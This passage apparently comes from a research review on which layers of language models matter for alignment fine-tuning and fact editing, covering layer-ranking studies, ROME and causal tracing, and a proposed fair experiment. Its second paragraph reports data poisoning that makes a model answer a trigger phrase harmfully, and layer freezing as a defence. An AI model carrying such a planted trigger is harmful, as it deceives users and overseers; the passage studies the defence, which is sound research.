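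Liu and colleagues then trained only the five layers of Llama 2 7B Chat with the lowest $\delta_\ell$. Over the first 50 steps, the test loss fell faster than when they trained the five layers with the highest $\delta_\ell$, and nearly as fast as when they trained the whole model. Since this model's activations change little after layer 15, they were probably comparing middle layers with later ones. If so, the result agrees fairly well with Zhao and colleagues' result. The evidence would be stronger if they had also trained five random layers and had measured final accuracy instead of early loss.

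They also tried freezing the same layers as a defence. After fine-tuning on poisoned data, the model gave a maximally harmful answer to a trigger phrase 35% of the time. Freezing the five critical layers during fine-tuning reduced this to 9%. Freezing five non-critical layers instead reduced it to 17.7%, so about two thirds of the protection did not depend on which five layers were frozen.

### Which parts of an update matter

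Shi, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Layer Significance in LLM Alignment*, looked for the parts of a finished update that a model can do without. They fine-tuned the model, then gave each weight matrix a dial between 0 and 1:

$$\theta_i = \theta_i^{\text{base}} + \sigma(s_i)\,\Delta\theta_i$$

Here $\Delta\theta_i$ is the change that training made to matrix $i$, and $\sigma$ turns the score $s_i$ into a number between 0 and 1. The researchers adjusted the scores to minimise the training loss, then ranked the matrices by the results. The paper calls each matrix a "layer", so Llama 2 7B has 224 "layers" in this sense, spread across its 32 transformer layers.

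The top 75% of matrices were nearly the same for three different instruction datasets. The overlap between two sets, meaning the number of matrices in both divided by the number in at least one, was 0.89 to 0.93, compared with about 0.60 for random sets of that size. At an overlap of 0.90, about 84% of the matrices left out for one dataset were also left out for the other, compared with 25% by chance. Repeating the procedure on one dataset with another random seed gave an overlap of 0.91 or 0.92, so changing the dataset made hardly more difference than changing the seed.

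Freezing the lowest quarter of the layers and training the rest slightly improved most scores. For Llama 2 7B with LoRA, MMLU rose from 44.6 to 45.8 and a conversation score rose from 4.02 to 4.33. For Mistral 7B, training only the top 30% of the layers worked nearly as well as training all of them.

These results don't show that the ranking was responsible, because other ways of choosing layers also do well. *Hierarchical Alignment* (2025) notes that LISA, which freezes most layers at random during training, can match or beat full fine-tuning. *Layer-wise LoRA fine-tuning* (2026) picks layers by a similarity measure and trains up to 50% fewer weights with little or no loss in performance. If such different rules all succeed, perhaps many subsets of layers are good enough.

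The agreement between datasets may not extend beyond conversation either. *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA* (2026) chose layers by path patching, a form of activation patching that follows particular routes through the network. In a small Qwen model, the important layers for four different tasks had an average overlap of 0.395, and the largest contributions came from early layers. This figure isn't directly comparable with 0.90 because smaller sets overlap less by chance. Two random sets of 30% of the layers would have an overlap of about 0.18. Even so, a layer ranking from one task may not identify the important layers for another.

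### Training one part of the network at a time

Removing a layer's update after training also tests something different from never training that layer. When all layers train together, later layers adjust to changes in earlier ones, and some of their updates may be unnecessary. *Not All LoRA Parameters Are Essential* (2025) found that adapters above a "boundary layer" are redundant once training has finished, provided the model has learned the task well. A large change near the output can therefore matter little to the trained model's performance.

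The direct test is to train different layers separately and compare the results. *Adding Alignment Control to Language Models* (2025) did this for preference training. In Llama 3.1 8B, training only the bottom layer gave a length-corrected win rate of 14.9% on AlpacaEval 2, a comparison of models' answers, against 4.0% for training only the top layer. Training the bottom three layers gave 16.4%, against 4.1% for the top three. The experiment did not cover the middle layers, and the paper gives only one learning rate for it. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) reports the same finding in much the same words, so it may not be an independent replication.

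*LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) aimed to make a 48-layer model safer without weakening its reasoning. Adapters in the middle layers (17 to 32) balanced safety and reasoning better than adapters in layers 5 to 20 or 25 to 40, with the same number of trainable weights in each group. None of the three groups included the last eight layers.

Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *L2-LoRA*, found the opposite of Zhao and colleagues on maths. They trained one layer of Llama 2 7B at a time, and training deeper layers improved maths more and harmed general question answering less. The two studies used different models and training data and trained different numbers of layers together, so it is hard to say why they disagree, and neither result establishes a general rule about maths, let alone alignment.

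### Editing a fact away from where it sits

Editing raises the same question on a much smaller scale. Here the researcher wants to change one fact, such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands, without retraining the model. A popular method, ROME, changes a single MLP matrix. As Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, explain, such methods treat the matrix $W$ as a lookup table. A vector $k$ for the subject goes in and a vector for the fact comes out, and the edit $\Delta$ makes a new fact $v^*$ come out instead:

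$$(W + \Delta)\,k \approx v^*$$

ROME edits a layer chosen by causal tracing, the kind of patching that Zhang and Nanda examined. Causal tracing adds noise to the subject's name, then restores activations to see which ones bring back the answer.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, first clearly showed that causal tracing is a poor way to choose a layer. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model, already knew. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect at every layer, then edited the model at nine different layers and recorded how much each edit raised the probability of a new, false answer. If tracing were a good guide, edits would work better at layers with a stronger tracing effect. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's usual choice, and close to zero at most other layers.

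In a regression predicting edit success, the choice of edited layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

Those two percentages exaggerate the contrast a little. ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer except the last, so tracing had little variation left to explain. But Hase and colleagues repeated the test with three other editing methods, including ordinary fine-tuning of one layer, and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. On average, the choice of layer then explained 58.5% of the variance. Tracing could have explained much of the rest, but it added at most 3.2 points. Even in the variant most like tracing, where the edited model had to give the right answer despite the noise, it added only about 3 points.

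Their explanation is that an edit can override information that other layers supply. Suppose the model outputs "Paris" if a running score is positive and "Rome" if it is negative, and layers 16 to 20 together add 4 to the score. An edit that makes layer 6 add −7 for the Eiffel Tower brings the total to −3, so the model outputs "Rome". Layer 6 never stored the fact, so tracing would find nothing there. The edit works because no later layer cancels its effect on the output.

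An edit has to be made at a layer where it can change the output, and there may be many such layers. The last layer is probably not one of them, because ROME's edit acts at the subject's name and, like a swap at the prompt's tokens, can affect the answer only through attention blocks above it.

Later work mostly agrees. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 16, 12 or 20 depending on the wording of the prompt, though it gives only a few such examples. Park and Jo tested editing in ordinary models and in models that fill in masked words in any order. Averaged over many facts, tracing and editing both favoured early-to-middle layers, but the ranges didn't quite match, so they chose which layers to edit by trying them. This is compatible with the results of Hase and colleagues, who compared tracing and editing fact by fact. Averaged traces may point to a reasonable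 range of layers even though the trace of one fact is almost no help in choosing where to edit that fact.

Better localisation might still help. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) selects individual neurons instead of a layer, and reports more successful edits with fewer side effects than methods based on causal tracing, but with some loss of fluency. However, it is hard to know whether a method has found the right neurons. *LACUNA* (2026) points out that comparing localisation methods only measures whether they agree. It therefore chooses which weights will store some information before the model learns it, so researchers have a known location to test against.

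### A fair test of the rule

None of these studies settles whether the layers that differ most between a base model and its aligned version are the best ones to retrain. A direct test would fine-tune the base model once and rank its 32 layers by how much they changed. It would then start again from the base model for each of four runs, training only eight layers in each: the eight most changed, the eight least changed, the middle eight and a random eight. Using the same adapter rank in each run would keep the number of trainable weights equal. A run that trained all 32 layers at a quarter of that rank would also have the same number of trainable weights.

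Each set of layers needs its own learning rate, because a rate that suits the middle layers may be too low for the top ones. Trying five rates for each of the four sets takes 20 runs, which are scored on validation data. Repeating each set's best rate with five random seeds takes another 20 runs, and the random set should contain different layers for each seed.

The test also has to measure what the model loses. Suppose a model retrained in its middle layers gains 10 points on the new task and loses 2 on general questions, while one retrained in its top layers gains 4 and loses 1. The second model lost less, but it also learned less. To compare the losses fairly, the researcher should save checkpoints during training and use the ones where each model has gained 4 points.
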